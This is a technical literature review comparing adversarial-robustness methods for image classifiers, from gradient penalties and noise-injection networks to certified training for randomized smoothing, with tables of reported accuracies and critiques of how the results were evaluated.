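Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, got much better results from a stronger version. They add (λ/2)‖∇L‖\*² to the loss, using the ℓ1 norm of the gradient for ℓ∞ attacks. Differentiating such a penalty exactly is slow, so they estimate the gradient's size by moving the image a short distance h in the attack direction d and measuring how much the loss changes:

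$$\|\nabla L(x)\|^2\approx\left(\frac{L(x+hd)-L(x)}{h}\right)^2$$

They tested each network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with four attacks, including one that uses no gradients, and kept the closest adversarial example any attack found. The table shows accuracies converted from their error rates.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 hours |
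| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 hours |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 hours |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 hours |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 hours |

Finlay and Oberman described the penalty as competitive with adversarial training and put the shortfall at about five percentage points. That is the gap in accuracy at 8/255 between the stronger penalty and adversarial training with a radius of 2/255. Adversarial training with a radius of 8/255 leads by almost 13 points. Adversarial training with the smaller radius also beats the stronger penalty in all three accuracy columns, though the differences in accuracy at 2/255 are close to sampling error. The penalty is faster, taking less than half the time.

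The penalty works best against small attacks, as expected, because it is measured very close to the image. With h = 0.01, the estimate changes each pixel value by only about 0.0002, less than a hundredth of the 8/255 that the attacker can use.

These tests were careful for 2019, and the gradient-free attack gives some protection against being misled by gradient masking. But they predate AutoAttack, and a defence of this type needs to be confirmed by later tests as well.

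### Simple and complex margin losses

A 2025 experiment shows how badly a gradient-based objective can mislead its users. Brooks, Davel and Mouton (2025), in *Does simple trump complex?*, compared two objectives that try to increase the margin, which is the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary. The simple one, by Elsayed and colleagues, estimates the margin from a first-order expansion:

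$$R(x)=\frac{z_y(x)-z_{y'}(x)}{\|\nabla z_y(x)-\nabla z_{y'}(x)\|_1}$$

where z_y is the score of the true label and z_y′ the score of a rival. It then charges the network whenever R falls below a target. The complex one, called DyART, uses the attack FAB to search for the boundary itself, charges small margins exponentially more, and calculates how each change in the weights would move the boundary. It also starts with a "burn-in" period of ordinary training.

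Brooks and colleagues trained a VGG-16, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 and added parts of DyART to the simple loss. They tested every version at 8/255 with APGD-CE, the component of AutoAttack that uses cross-entropy, and then with full AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under APGD-CE | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.24% | 0% | 0% |
| Simple margin loss | 87.35% | 14.29% | 0% |
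| Simple loss with burn-in | 86.44% | 27.64% | 0% |
| Simple loss with burn-in and exponential charge | 83.60% | 49.26% | 0.13% |
| Simple loss with FAB | 85.24% | 5.40% | 0% |
| DyART | 72.81% | 33.52% | 33.24% |

The fourth system appears far more robust than DyART under APGD-CE but has almost no robustness under AutoAttack. This is gradient masking, and the simple loss makes it easy because training treats the denominator of R as a constant to save computation. The network can therefore raise its estimated margin by enlarging its scores, without a penalty for the larger gradients that result. Very large scores make the cross-entropy gradient vanish, which would explain why APGD-CE failed.

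Neither burn-in nor the exponential charge raised the simple loss's accuracy under AutoAttack above 0.13%, so these results do not support the conclusion by Brooks and colleagues that both additions improve robustness. They also credited DyART's success to its accurate calculation of how the weights affect the margin. This is plausible, but they list no system with every part of DyART except that calculation, so the experiment does not isolate its effect.

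### RobustBench in 2026

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reviewed all 186 adversarially trained models on the main RobustBench tables in July 2026. The newest model dated from 2024. MeanSparse held first place on each of the tables below.

| Test | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy without MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 84.97% |
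| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 59.56% |

In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) modify a network after adversarial training instead of changing the training objective. They freeze its weights and insert a filter before each activation function. The filter replaces any value close to its channel's average with that average, on the theory that small variations around the average carry little information about the label but can still help an attacker. The cut-off is a multiple of the channel's standard deviation, and they choose the multiple that gives the most robustness without hurting clean accuracy.

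Amini and colleagues say they add the filter after training because it has no gradient inside the range that it flattens. The missing gradient could also obstruct gradient-based attacks. AutoAttack partly checks for this because one of its component attacks doesn't use gradients. RobustBench, which aims to show the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found, invites adaptive attacks on its entries for reasons like this. An attack that replaced the filter with a smooth approximation would be a better test of the last two or three points.

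The CIFAR-10 record builds on a network with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). They trained it with the TRADES loss, using β = 5. The original TRADES network has 53.1%, so accuracy rose by about 20 points without a new main objective. The newer network is much larger and was trained on 500 million samples, with seven generated images for every real one. They also used weight averaging and label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full certainty, so data and size may not account for the entire gain.

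In their other runs, a network less than a third the size of the previous record-holder reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69%, on the same training budget because it trained on more images. Another network reached 71.7% without training on any real CIFAR-10 images. By comparison, an earlier change to the architecture had raised the record by only 0.4 points.

On ImageNet, by contrast, generated images cannot explain most of the progress, because Bunzel counted 29 of the 30 robust models as using no additional data. Newer architectures probably explain more of it, as the current leader is a Swin-L, a large transformer.

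Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to more than 200 training runs and predicted that, with more scale, CIFAR-10 robustness would level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips then available. Part of the remaining error seems to come from invalid test images. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to label the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network. They judged 727 of these invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or turned it into something else. Leaving those images out raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three colleagues are a very small panel, but a perfect score at this attack radius may well be impossible.

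Robustness still reduces clean accuracy. Bunzel compared robust networks with normally trained ones of the same architecture and found that the robust ones were less accurate on clean images by an average of 7.9 points for ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 leader has a smaller gap than most, but it is still 5.9 points less accurate than the best normally trained classifier.

### Combining explicit methods

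Most leading systems already combine several explicit methods, but few experiments show what each one adds. Jakubovitz and Giryes (2018) made an early attempt to show this in *Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization*. They continued training a trained network with a penalty on the sum of the squared entries of its Jacobian. This sum also determines how much Gaussian noise moves the scores on average, so the penalty should only partly overlap with adversarial training.

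They reported that adding adversarial training to the penalty increased robustness further. The evidence is weak by current standards because they relied on the attacks FGSM, JSMA and DeepFool. FGSM takes only a single step, and DeepFool can overestimate robustness. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, TRADES kept 61.4% accuracy against DeepFool but 56.6% against PGD.

Adversarial logit pairing is a warning about accepting such results. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) added a penalty to adversarial training on the distance between the network's scores for a clean image and for its attacked copy:

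$$\alpha L\big(f(x'),y\big)+(1-\alpha)L\big(f(x),y\big)+\frac1\lambda\,\|f(x)-f(x')\|_2$$

Adversarial logit pairing had a reported accuracy of 27.9% on ImageNet against a PGD attack that tries to produce a particular wrong label. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye then attacked the network more thoroughly under the same threat model and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. The training objective is very close to that of TRADES, which has held up far better. One difference is that TRADES creates attacked images by maximising the same gap that it penalises, whereas logit pairing creates them by maximising the ordinary loss. Whether or not this explains the failure, adding a sensible-looking penalty to adversarial training does not guarantee a real gain.

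AWP provides better evidence, because AutoAttack results exist both with and without it. RobustBench lists robust accuracies of 53.08% for TRADES and 56.17% for TRADES with AWP, on the same architecture. The older table in *Initial Query* also has a network trained with a TRADES-style loss and extra unlabelled images, but without AWP. Together, these results give a rough factorial comparison of AWP and extra data.

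| | Without AWP | With AWP | Gain from AWP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 training images only | 53.08% | 56.17% | 3.09 points |
| With extra unlabelled images | 59.53% | 60.04% | 0.51 points |

AWP alone adds 3.1 points and the extra images alone add 6.5, but together they add only 7.0, probably because both reduce robust overfitting. The comparison is imperfect because the networks in the first row have 34 layers and those in the second have 28. The half-point that AWP adds on top of the extra images is also about the size of the sampling error for a single accuracy on 10,000 images.

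## Benchmark experiments: adding dropout or noise to adversarial training

During training, AWP moves a network's weights in the worst direction it can find. Stochastic networks instead change their weights, connections or hidden values at random, usually at test time too. Since 2018 several groups have added such randomness to adversarial training and reported gains of roughly 7 to 17 points in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Most of the attacks used to measure these gains followed the gradient of one random draw at a time, so the gains may partly reflect the difficulty of finding a useful gradient.

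### How the networks add randomness

The simplest stochastic network keeps dropout on at test time. Stochastic activation pruning is similar but mostly keeps large outputs. It samples a layer's outputs with probabilities proportional to their magnitude, sets the ones it never draws to zero, and scales up the rest to keep the average unchanged. Users can apply it to a pretrained network.

The "noise layer" that Li and colleagues review comes from random self-ensemble (RSE). RSE adds Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer (a layer that slides small filters across the image) and averages the outputs of several runs. The developer sets the noise's standard deviation by hand, often to 0.2 at the input and 0.1 in later layers.

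He, Rakin and Fan (2019), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, made the strength of the noise trainable. In its main form, parametric noise injection (PNI) replaces each weight v in layer l with

$$\tilde v=v+\alpha_l\,\eta,\qquad \eta\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma_l^2)$$

Here σ_l is the standard deviation of the layer's weights, and α_l is a single number that training adjusts. Because the noise scales with the weights, a network cannot escape it by enlarging one layer and shrinking the next, as it can with ordinary additive noise. Training can still reduce α_l itself. The loss gives equal weight to clean and attacked images:

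$$\tfrac12 L\big(f_{\tilde\theta}(x),y\big)+\tfrac12 L\big(f_{\tilde\theta}(x'),y\big)$$

PNI disturbs every weight independently. Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, a team that includes Nemcovsky, let the disturbances move together. Coloured noise injection (CNI) uses noise with covariance

$$\Sigma=\Lambda+VV^{\top}$$

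where Λ is diagonal and V has a handful of columns, five in the main experiments. Each column is a pattern in which many weights shift at once, and adversarial training learns both Λ and V. With no columns, CNI reduces to PNI.

Learn2Perturb adds the learned noise to the hidden layers' outputs instead. Its training alternates between updating the weights and updating the noise strengths, and an extra loss term keeps the noise from shrinking toward zero.

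Adv-BNN, from Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, applies adversarial training to a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight in place of a single value. Each run draws the weights as w = μ + e^s ε, with ε standard normal noise, and training adjusts both μ and s to minimise

$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(y_i\mid x_i',w)+\frac{\lambda}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q_{\mu,s}\,\|\,p_0\big)$$

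The sum is ordinary cross-entropy on attacked images. The KL term pulls the weight distribution q towards a fixed Gaussian p₀, which keeps some randomness in the network. At test time Adv-BNN averages the class probabilities from 10 to 20 runs, so it already includes the kind of averaging that smoothing uses.

### Results in the original papers

The table shows CIFAR-10 results for the three methods, each compared with plain adversarial training on the same architecture. The attack is PGD with a radius of 8/255, except for Adv-BNN, where the radius is 0.035 (about 9/255).

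| Method and network | Clean accuracy, plain | Clean accuracy, noisy | Robust accuracy, plain | Robust accuracy, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adv-BNN, VGG-16 | 80.3% | 79.7% | 31.1% | 45.4% |
| PNI, ResNet-20 | 83.84% | 84.89% | 39.14% | 45.94% |
| CNI, ResNet-20 | 83.84% | 78.48% | 39.14% | 48.84% |
| CNI, WideResNet-28-4 | 86.08% | 84.42% | 38.58% | 55.76% |

None of these papers reports averaging gradients over several draws at each step. Liu and colleagues' attack used one new draw of the weights at each step.

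The largest gain, 17 points for CNI on the WideResNet, is in large part because the baseline was low. Plain adversarial training did slightly worse there than on the much smaller ResNet-20, although the attack used ten steps on the WideResNet and seven on the ResNet-20. In the same comparison, MMA, a noise-free method that trains for larger margins, had 54.86% robust accuracy. CNI's lead over MMA is 0.9 points, which is less than the standard deviation of MMA's result between runs.

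Adding noise to both the weights and the layers' outputs improved robust accuracy less than adding it to the weights alone. On ResNet-20, PNI raised robust accuracy by 6.8 points with noise in the weights, 4.7 with noise in the outputs and 4.4 with both. The corresponding gains for CNI were 9.7, 6.3 and 6.9 points.

The noisy networks had less of an advantage under other attacks. The C&W attack searches for the smallest ℓ2 change that alters the label, so a more robust network should require a larger one. On a ResNet-20 with four times the usual width, He and colleagues found an average change of 1.95 with PNI and 1.97 without it. PNI did better on a ResNet-18, where the average was 2.62 with PNI and 2.39 without it.

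Zheltonozhskii and colleagues also ran two black-box attacks on ResNet-20:

| Training | Transferred PGD | NAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 58.8% | 33.17% |
| PNI | 54.6% | 47.17% |
| CNI | 54.1% | 48.91% |

NAttack's changes to an image are based on the target network's outputs, which noise makes unreliable. The transferred attack doesn't need those outputs, and against it both noisy networks were more than four points less accurate than the plain one. Part of this gap reflects the noisy networks' lower clean accuracy, but the result suggests that noise mainly hinders attacks that rely on the noisy network's outputs.

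CNI's accuracy also fell from 48.8% against a seven-step attack to about 33% against attacks with many steps, so the seven-step attack missed many adversarial examples that a longer attack found. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues took their tests as confirmation that the robustness was real, but a drop of nearly 16 points is poor support for that conclusion.

### Random filters and random weights since 2023

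Later methods concentrate the randomness near the input. *Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters* (Dong and Xu, 2023) replaces some of the filters in a convolutional layer with random ones. The weights of a random filter of width r come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/r², and training adjusts only the remaining filters. The idea comes from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which shows that a suitable random projection approximately preserves the distances between points. Random filters can therefore retain much of the information in an image without training.

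During training, the developer draws one set of filters to create the attacked images and another to update the weights. This teaches the network to resist attacks made for different filters.

The proportion and position of the random filters matter. Dong and Xu's best ResNet-18 had 75% random filters in its first layer. Making that whole layer random lowered clean accuracy from 83.8% to 73.6%, and spreading random filters through the first block of layers lowered it to 73.8%. Accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 63.6% with random filters in the second layer to 48.1% with them in the fourteenth, which is almost the same as with no random filters. *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (2026) uses the same filters in a network for medical images and also keeps part of each layer trainable, because too many random filters make training difficult.

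*Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling* (Ma, Dong and Xu, 2023) presents constrained trainable random weights (CTRW), which multiply the values entering a convolutional layer by random numbers. Training sets the mean and standard deviation of these numbers, with a lower bound on the standard deviation.

The two teams used the same ResNet-18 baseline on CIFAR-10, so their results fit in one table. PGD takes 20 steps.

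| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 81.84% | 56.70% | 52.16% | 47.69% |
| With additive noise | 81.24% | 59.19% | 57.61% | 62.25% |
| With multiplicative noise | 83.16% | 61.92% | 59.49% | 63.78% |
| With random projection filters | 83.79% | 62.71% | 61.27% | 64.38% |
| With CTRW, no lower bound | 83.64% | 58.93% | 54.59% | 54.99% |
| With CTRW | 83.69% | 66.49% | 69.48% | 73.56% |

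These gains are impressive, but the attacks rank in the wrong order. AutoAttack should do more damage than PGD, as it does to the plain network, but it does less damage than PGD to every stochastic network in the table. CTRW is also less accurate under one step of FGSM than under twenty steps of PGD, which Athalye and colleagues list as a warning sign of gradient masking.

The test procedure probably explains much of this. Dong and Xu create each adversarial image using one draw of the filters and classify it using another, and neither team reports averaging over draws. Dong and Xu also describe AutoAttack as a set of four attacks, which is the version for fixed networks. An attack from that version that succeeds on one draw of the filters can easily fail on the next.

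CTRW's lower bound makes such failures more likely. Ma and colleagues chose it to make the gradients from different draws less similar, so that an attack on one draw would transfer poorly to the next. Without the bound, training reduced most of the standard deviations almost to zero, and accuracy under PGD fell by about 15 points. EOT is the obvious way to attack a model with dissimilar gradients, but neither team reports using it.

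CTRW's score is also hard to believe compared with those of fixed networks. Ma and colleagues reported about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack with a WideResNet-34. That is 18 points higher than TRADES with AWP on a similar network, and about the same as the CIFAR-10 record, which was set with a far larger fixed network.

### Noise without adversarial training

Learned noise gives almost no protection without adversarial training. When He and colleagues trained PNI on clean images only, every layer's α fell below 0.01, and the network was 92.1% accurate on clean images but 0% accurate under PGD. Noise makes clean images harder to classify, so ordinary training removes it. With adversarial training, the noise survived mainly in the early layers. α reached 0.77 in one of them but stayed below 0.01 in the last seven layers.

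The noise also had to be present when the training attacks were created. When it was left out at that stage, one α grew to 5.9, and the network's final accuracy was 71% on clean data and 18% under PGD.

Liu and colleagues likewise found that a Bayesian network without adversarial training was no more robust than an undefended one. Attacks transferred easily between the two, which suggests they had learned similar functions.

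Under PGD attack, ResNet-20 has 0% accuracy with no defence, 0% with PNI alone, 39.1% with adversarial training alone and 45.9% with both. The combined gain is 6.8 points more than the sum of the separate gains. This isn't strong evidence that the methods reinforce each other, because the network with PNI alone had hardly any noise left, so the comparison doesn't show what noise of the same strength would have done without adversarial training.

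Fixed noise can't disappear in this way. He and colleagues report 40% accuracy under PGD for RSE without adversarial training, though on a different architecture. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks*, Dziedzic and Krishnan (2020) used EOT to attack a network with RSE's noise layers. Averaging over ten draws of the noise lowered accuracy by about ten points compared with plain PGD, and further draws made little difference. They concluded that the noise was still obscuring useful gradients, so the remaining accuracy may also overstate the network's robustness.

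Their comparison is the best evidence here that noise can add to adversarial training, because it attacked the randomised networks with EOT and tested each defence alone. On ResNet-20, adversarial training did better than noise layers under PGD but worse under C&W. Combining the two did better than adversarial training alone under both attacks, on both CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The combination also beat PNI in most settings.

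Dziedzic and Krishnan tuned the noise strength by hand because learning it during training, as PNI does, usually made the noise too weak to help. They also tried the black-box Boundary attack, which takes a random walk along the boundary of a class. It failed against the noise layers because the boundary kept moving, and only about 20% of the attack's starting images still fooled the network on the next run. This is weak evidence of how well the network would resist a black-box attack that repeated its queries.

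### Noise during training and noise at test time

He et al. also tested their PNI networks with the noise switched off. This separates two possible benefits of noise, since using it in training might produce a better fixed network and using it at test time might make that network harder to attack. The table gives accuracy under seven-step PGD.

| Network | Plain adversarial training | PNI, noise on at test time | PNI, noise off at test time |
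|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 39.1% | 45.9% | 31.6% |
| ResNet-32 | 42.1% | 43.5% | 35.3% |
| ResNet-44 | 40.8% | 48.5% | 39.6% |
| ResNet-56 | 40.1% | 46.3% | 41.6% |
| ResNet-20, four times as wide | 46.1% | 49.1% | 43.8% |

With the noise off, PNI was less robust than plain adversarial training in every case except ResNet-56. Two other widths of ResNet-20 showed the same pattern. The gain therefore usually depended on noise at test time.

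The training loss may explain part of the shortfall. PNI trains equally on clean and attacked images, so if the baseline trained only on attacked images, PNI would probably lose some robustness and gain clean accuracy. On ResNet-20, PNI with the noise off had 85.5% clean accuracy, and the baseline had 83.8%.

He et al. nevertheless argued that PNI works mainly as a regulariser and doesn't rely on confusing the attacker. The table makes this hard to accept, because switching the noise on barely changes ResNet-20's clean accuracy but raises its accuracy under attack by 14 points. An attacker who knows the weights could create images with the noise switched off, and many of them would probably fool the noisy network too, since the two versions perform so similarly on clean images.

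Noise used only at test time has a different problem, which is that the network has never learned to tolerate it. When Dziedzic and Krishnan added noise to a network's weights only at test time, a standard deviation of 0.01 did not improve robustness, and 0.02 reduced the network to random guessing. A network trained with the noise could handle a standard deviation of 0.07 and became more robust, but lost some clean accuracy.

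A developer can also use randomness only during training. In *Adversarial Robustness via Stochastic Regularization of Neural Activation Sensitivity*, Fidel, Bitton and colleagues (2020) make five randomly altered copies of each training image and penalise the network when its hidden values differ between the original and the copies. They add a Jacobian penalty to push the decision boundary away from the training images. The finished network is deterministic, so attackers don't need EOT. But Fidel and colleagues expect their penalty to bring the loss gradient close to zero around each image, which risks gradient masking.

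*Distributional Adversarial Loss* describes a version of random projection filters that would help to separate the two effects. This version trains several networks, each with its own fixed random filters, and takes a majority vote. Any robustness it keeps cannot come from redrawing the filters after an attack.

### Ordinary dropout

None of the experiments on PNI, CNI, Adv-BNN, random filters or CTRW includes ordinary dropout as a control, so they do not establish how adding dropout to adversarial training affects robust accuracy.

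The closest comparison for dropout at test time is the multiplicative noise in Dong and Xu's experiment. Dropout with probability q multiplies each value by 0 or 1/(1−q), so the multiplier has a mean of 1 and a variance of q/(1−q), which is 1 at q = ½. Dong and Xu drew their multipliers from a normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 1, a variant known as Gaussian dropout. This noise raised clean accuracy by 1.3 points and accuracy under PGD by 7.3 points, but the attack did not average over the noise.

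PNI tested with its noise off is a rough guide to ordinary dropout, which is active only during training. Zheltonozhskii and colleagues point out that PNI's noise has the same form as variational dropout, which also learns the noise strength during training, though with a Bayesian objective instead of an adversarial one. PNI's mostly negative results are a reason for caution about dropout, but they may not carry over because PNI adds noise to the weights, mainly in the early layers.

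Dropout might still help by reducing robust overfitting, though a fair test would need early stopping both with and without dropout. The test would be easy to run, because a network with dropout turned off at test time is deterministic, so the standard version of AutoAttack applies.

### What a fixed attack cannot show

A score under plain PGD cannot distinguish a network with fewer adversarial examples from one whose noise sends the attack in the wrong direction.

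Liu and colleagues and He and colleagues both tried to rule out the second explanation by adding steps to the attack. Adv-BNN's accuracy hardly changed between 20 and 1,000 steps. PNI's accuracy levelled off at 40 steps and stayed above that of plain adversarial training up to 100. Liu and colleagues argued that the noise cancels out over many steps because each step uses a new draw.

An invented example shows why it may not. Suppose that raising a certain pixel's value always increases the average loss, but the gradient's standard deviation between draws is four times its mean. A single draw then has the right sign only 60% of the time. PGD uses only the sign, so it moves the pixel by 2/255 in the right direction on 60% of steps and in the wrong direction on the rest. The pixel always stays within 8/255 of its original value.

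After seven steps, the average change in the right direction is 29% of the maximum. With more steps it rises to 55% and stays there, because steps with the wrong sign keep moving the pixel back. A researcher would see accuracy level off and might conclude that the attack had reached full strength. Averaging 20 draws at each step gives the right sign 87% of the time, and the average change then settles at 96% of the maximum.

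Adv-BNN lost its lead under such averaging on STL-10, a set of 96 by 96 pixel photographs. Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on "Adv-BNN"*, measured 30.3% robust accuracy for Adv-BNN and 30.6% for plain adversarial training.

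## Certified-accuracy experiments: changing the training objective of a smoothed classifier

Certifying an image involves no attack, so the doubts about random gradients that apply to results for stochastic networks do not apply to certified accuracy. Certified accuracy depends only on how often the base classifier labels noisy copies of an image correctly, which a developer can increase by changing the training objective.

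### Training on noisy images

A network trained only on clean images usually fails on noisy ones. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* lists results for three earlier smoothing methods on CIFAR-10. At an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, they certified 10% to 13% of the test images when the base classifiers were trained on clean images, and 56% to 70% when they were trained with noise. A classifier that always gave the same label would score 10% at any radius. The classifiers trained without noise behave much like this, since they still certify 7% to 10% at a radius of 3.

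In *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, Pal and Sulam found that whether noise training reduces a smoothed classifier's error on unaltered inputs depends on how far apart the regions belonging to one class are. Their simplest example has a single number as input. In a version with round numbers, the correct label is 1 between 0 and 2 and between 3 and 5, and 0 everywhere else. The smoothing noise is uniform over an interval 9 units wide. Label 1 covers only 4 units in total, less than half of the interval, so the smoothed classifier always predicts 0 and is wrong on 80% of the range from 0 to 5.

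If the developer trains the network with uniform noise over an interval 3 units wide, most noisy training points near the gap between 2 and 3 have label 1, so the network learns to output 1 everywhere from 0 to 5. Those 5 units are enough for label 1 to win the vote throughout the range, so the smoothed classifier is wrong only in the gap, which is 20% of the range. If the gap were 3 units wide, the network trained with the same noise would not output 1 across the whole gap, and the smoothed classifier would still never output 1.

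Pal and Sulam also proved that training with noise can make a smoothed classifier less accurate. When the regions of a class are compact and far apart, training noise shrinks each of them and smoothing then shrinks them again. Training noise seems to help with photographs. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, some training noise always reduced the smoothed classifier's error, though the best amount did not always equal the smoothing noise. The theory covers only two-class problems and clean error, but certified accuracy at any radius cannot exceed clean accuracy.

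*Analyzing Accuracy Loss in Randomized Smoothing Defenses* (2020) argues that training with noise narrows the set of functions a network can fit to its training data. This makes the smoothed classifier more robust but less expressive, so some loss of clean accuracy is expected.

### SmoothAdv: attacking the averaged output

Noise training uses random changes, and the obvious next step is to add adversarial ones. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, did this with a method called SmoothAdv, which attacks the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier. If F_y(z) is the probability that the base network gives the true label y on input z, the attack looks for

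$$\hat x=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}F_y(x'+\eta_i)\Big)$$

where η₁, …, η_m are draws of Gaussian noise. The average is inside the logarithm. EOT in its usual form averages the loss, which puts the logarithm inside the average, and Cohen and colleagues had found that version ineffective against smoothed classifiers.

A two-class example shows why the order matters. Suppose one change to the image gives the true label a probability of 0.9 on 70% of noisy copies and 0.001 on the rest, while a second gives it 0.4 on every copy. The first has the higher average loss, 2.15 against 0.92, because the loss is very large on the other 30% of copies. But the true label still wins 70% of the votes under the first change and none under the second. SmoothAdv selects the second because it lowers the true label's average probability further, to 0.4 instead of 0.63.

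Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw m noise vectors for each image, with m between 1 and 8.
2. Attack the image for 2 to 10 steps, using the same noise vectors to estimate the gradient at every step.
3. Add those noise vectors to the attacked image.
4. Update the weights to reduce the ordinary cross-entropy on the resulting m noisy images.

Salman and colleagues used the same architectures and certification procedure as Cohen and colleagues. The table gives the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 of the best network at each ℓ2 radius.

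| Training | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 61% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 17% |
| SmoothAdv | 73% | 58% | 48% | 38% | 33% |
| SmoothAdv with pre-training and unlabelled images | 81% | 63% | 52% | 37% | 33% |

The gains of 12 to 16 points are probably slightly overstated, because SmoothAdv's figures were chosen from a large grid of attacks, radii and noise levels, while those for plain noise training were chosen from only four networks. Extra data helped at small radii but made almost no difference at radii of 1.0 and above.

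The drawback is easier to see at a single noise level. These CIFAR-10 networks all use σ = 0.5, and the SmoothAdv networks were trained with a two-step attack that searches for the nearest adversarial example.

| Training | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 65% | 41% | 23% | 9% |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 0.25 | 64% | 46% | 30% | 15% |
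| SmoothAdv, ε = 1 | 57% | 46% | 33% | 23% |
| SmoothAdv, ε = 2 | 47% | 41% | 35% | 26% |

Training with the smallest attack raises certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 by 7 points and lowers clean accuracy by one point. Raising ε to 2 adds another 5 points at that radius, but it lowers clean accuracy by 17 more points and eliminates the advantage at a radius of 0.5.

Salman and colleagues also tried ordinary adversarial training, in which the attack targets the base classifier, with and without adding noise to the attacked images. The resulting smoothed classifiers had lower certified accuracy than SmoothAdv at every radius. A developer therefore can't expect the full benefit from smoothing a network that someone else has adversarially trained, because the training attack has to take the smoothing into account.

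### MACER, consistency regularisation, SmoothMix and CAT-RS

Later objectives pursue the same goal by other routes. Write F̂(x) for the base network's class probabilities averaged over noisy copies of x.

MACER, by Zhai and colleagues, needs no attack. It applies the formula for the certified radius to F̂(x) and penalises correctly classified images whose radius r̂ is below a target γ:

$$-\log\hat F_y(x)+\lambda\max\big(0,\;\gamma-\hat r(x)\big)$$

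Consistency regularisation, by Jeong and Shin, adds two terms to the ordinary loss on noisy images:

$$\mathbb E_\eta\Big[L\big(F(x+\eta),y\big)+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\hat F(x)\,\|\,F(x+\eta)\big)\Big]+\mu\,H\big(\hat F(x)\big)$$

The KL term pulls the prediction on each noisy copy towards the average prediction, and the entropy term H keeps that average from spreading across many classes. TRADES also has a consistency term, but a version with random noise gave almost no robustness to ℓ∞ attacks. Random noise works better here because the smoothed classifier also takes its vote over random noise.

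SmoothMix trains on mixtures (1 − t)x + tx̃ of an image x and an adversarial example x̃ for the smoothed classifier. The target moves towards equal probabilities for all classes as t grows, which discourages the network from being too confident near the boundary.

CAT-RS treats images differently according to how reliably the network labels their noisy copies. When the labelling is unreliable, it leaves out the copies with the highest losses. When the labelling is reliable, it perturbs the noise adversarially and trains on the worst copy.

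*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2024) compared all of these on CIFAR-10. The table shows its results for σ = 0.5.

| Training | Clean | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain noise training | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| MACER | 64.7% | 57.4% | 49.5% | 34.0% | 19.2% |
| SmoothAdv | 65.3% | 57.8% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
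| Consistency | 64.1% | 57.6% | 50.3% | 35.9% | 22.6% |
| SmoothMix | 60.6% | 55.2% | 49.3% | 37.6% | 26.4% |
| CAT-RS | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |

Every special objective lowers clean accuracy by 3 to 8 points compared with plain noise training. Certified accuracy is about the same or slightly lower at a radius of 0.25, and higher at larger radii. At σ = 1, the special objectives only do better beyond a radius of about 0.5.

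A developer who can choose σ for each radius should compare the best network from each training method at that radius. With σ of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, CAT-RS beats plain noise training by only 1.4 points at a radius of 0.25, but by 8.8 points at 0.5 and 14.7 at 1.0. On ImageNet at σ = 1, CAT-RS gains 0.4 points at a radius of 0.5 and 7.4 at 2.0, with no loss of clean accuracy.

Sun and colleagues trace this pattern to how researchers have scored their methods. Most reported the average certified radius, which rewards near-certainty on easy images. Raising the correct label's share of votes from 99% to 99.9% on one image adds about as much to the average as raising it from 0 to 76% on another. The newer objectives improve results on easy images but do worse than plain noise training on hard ones.

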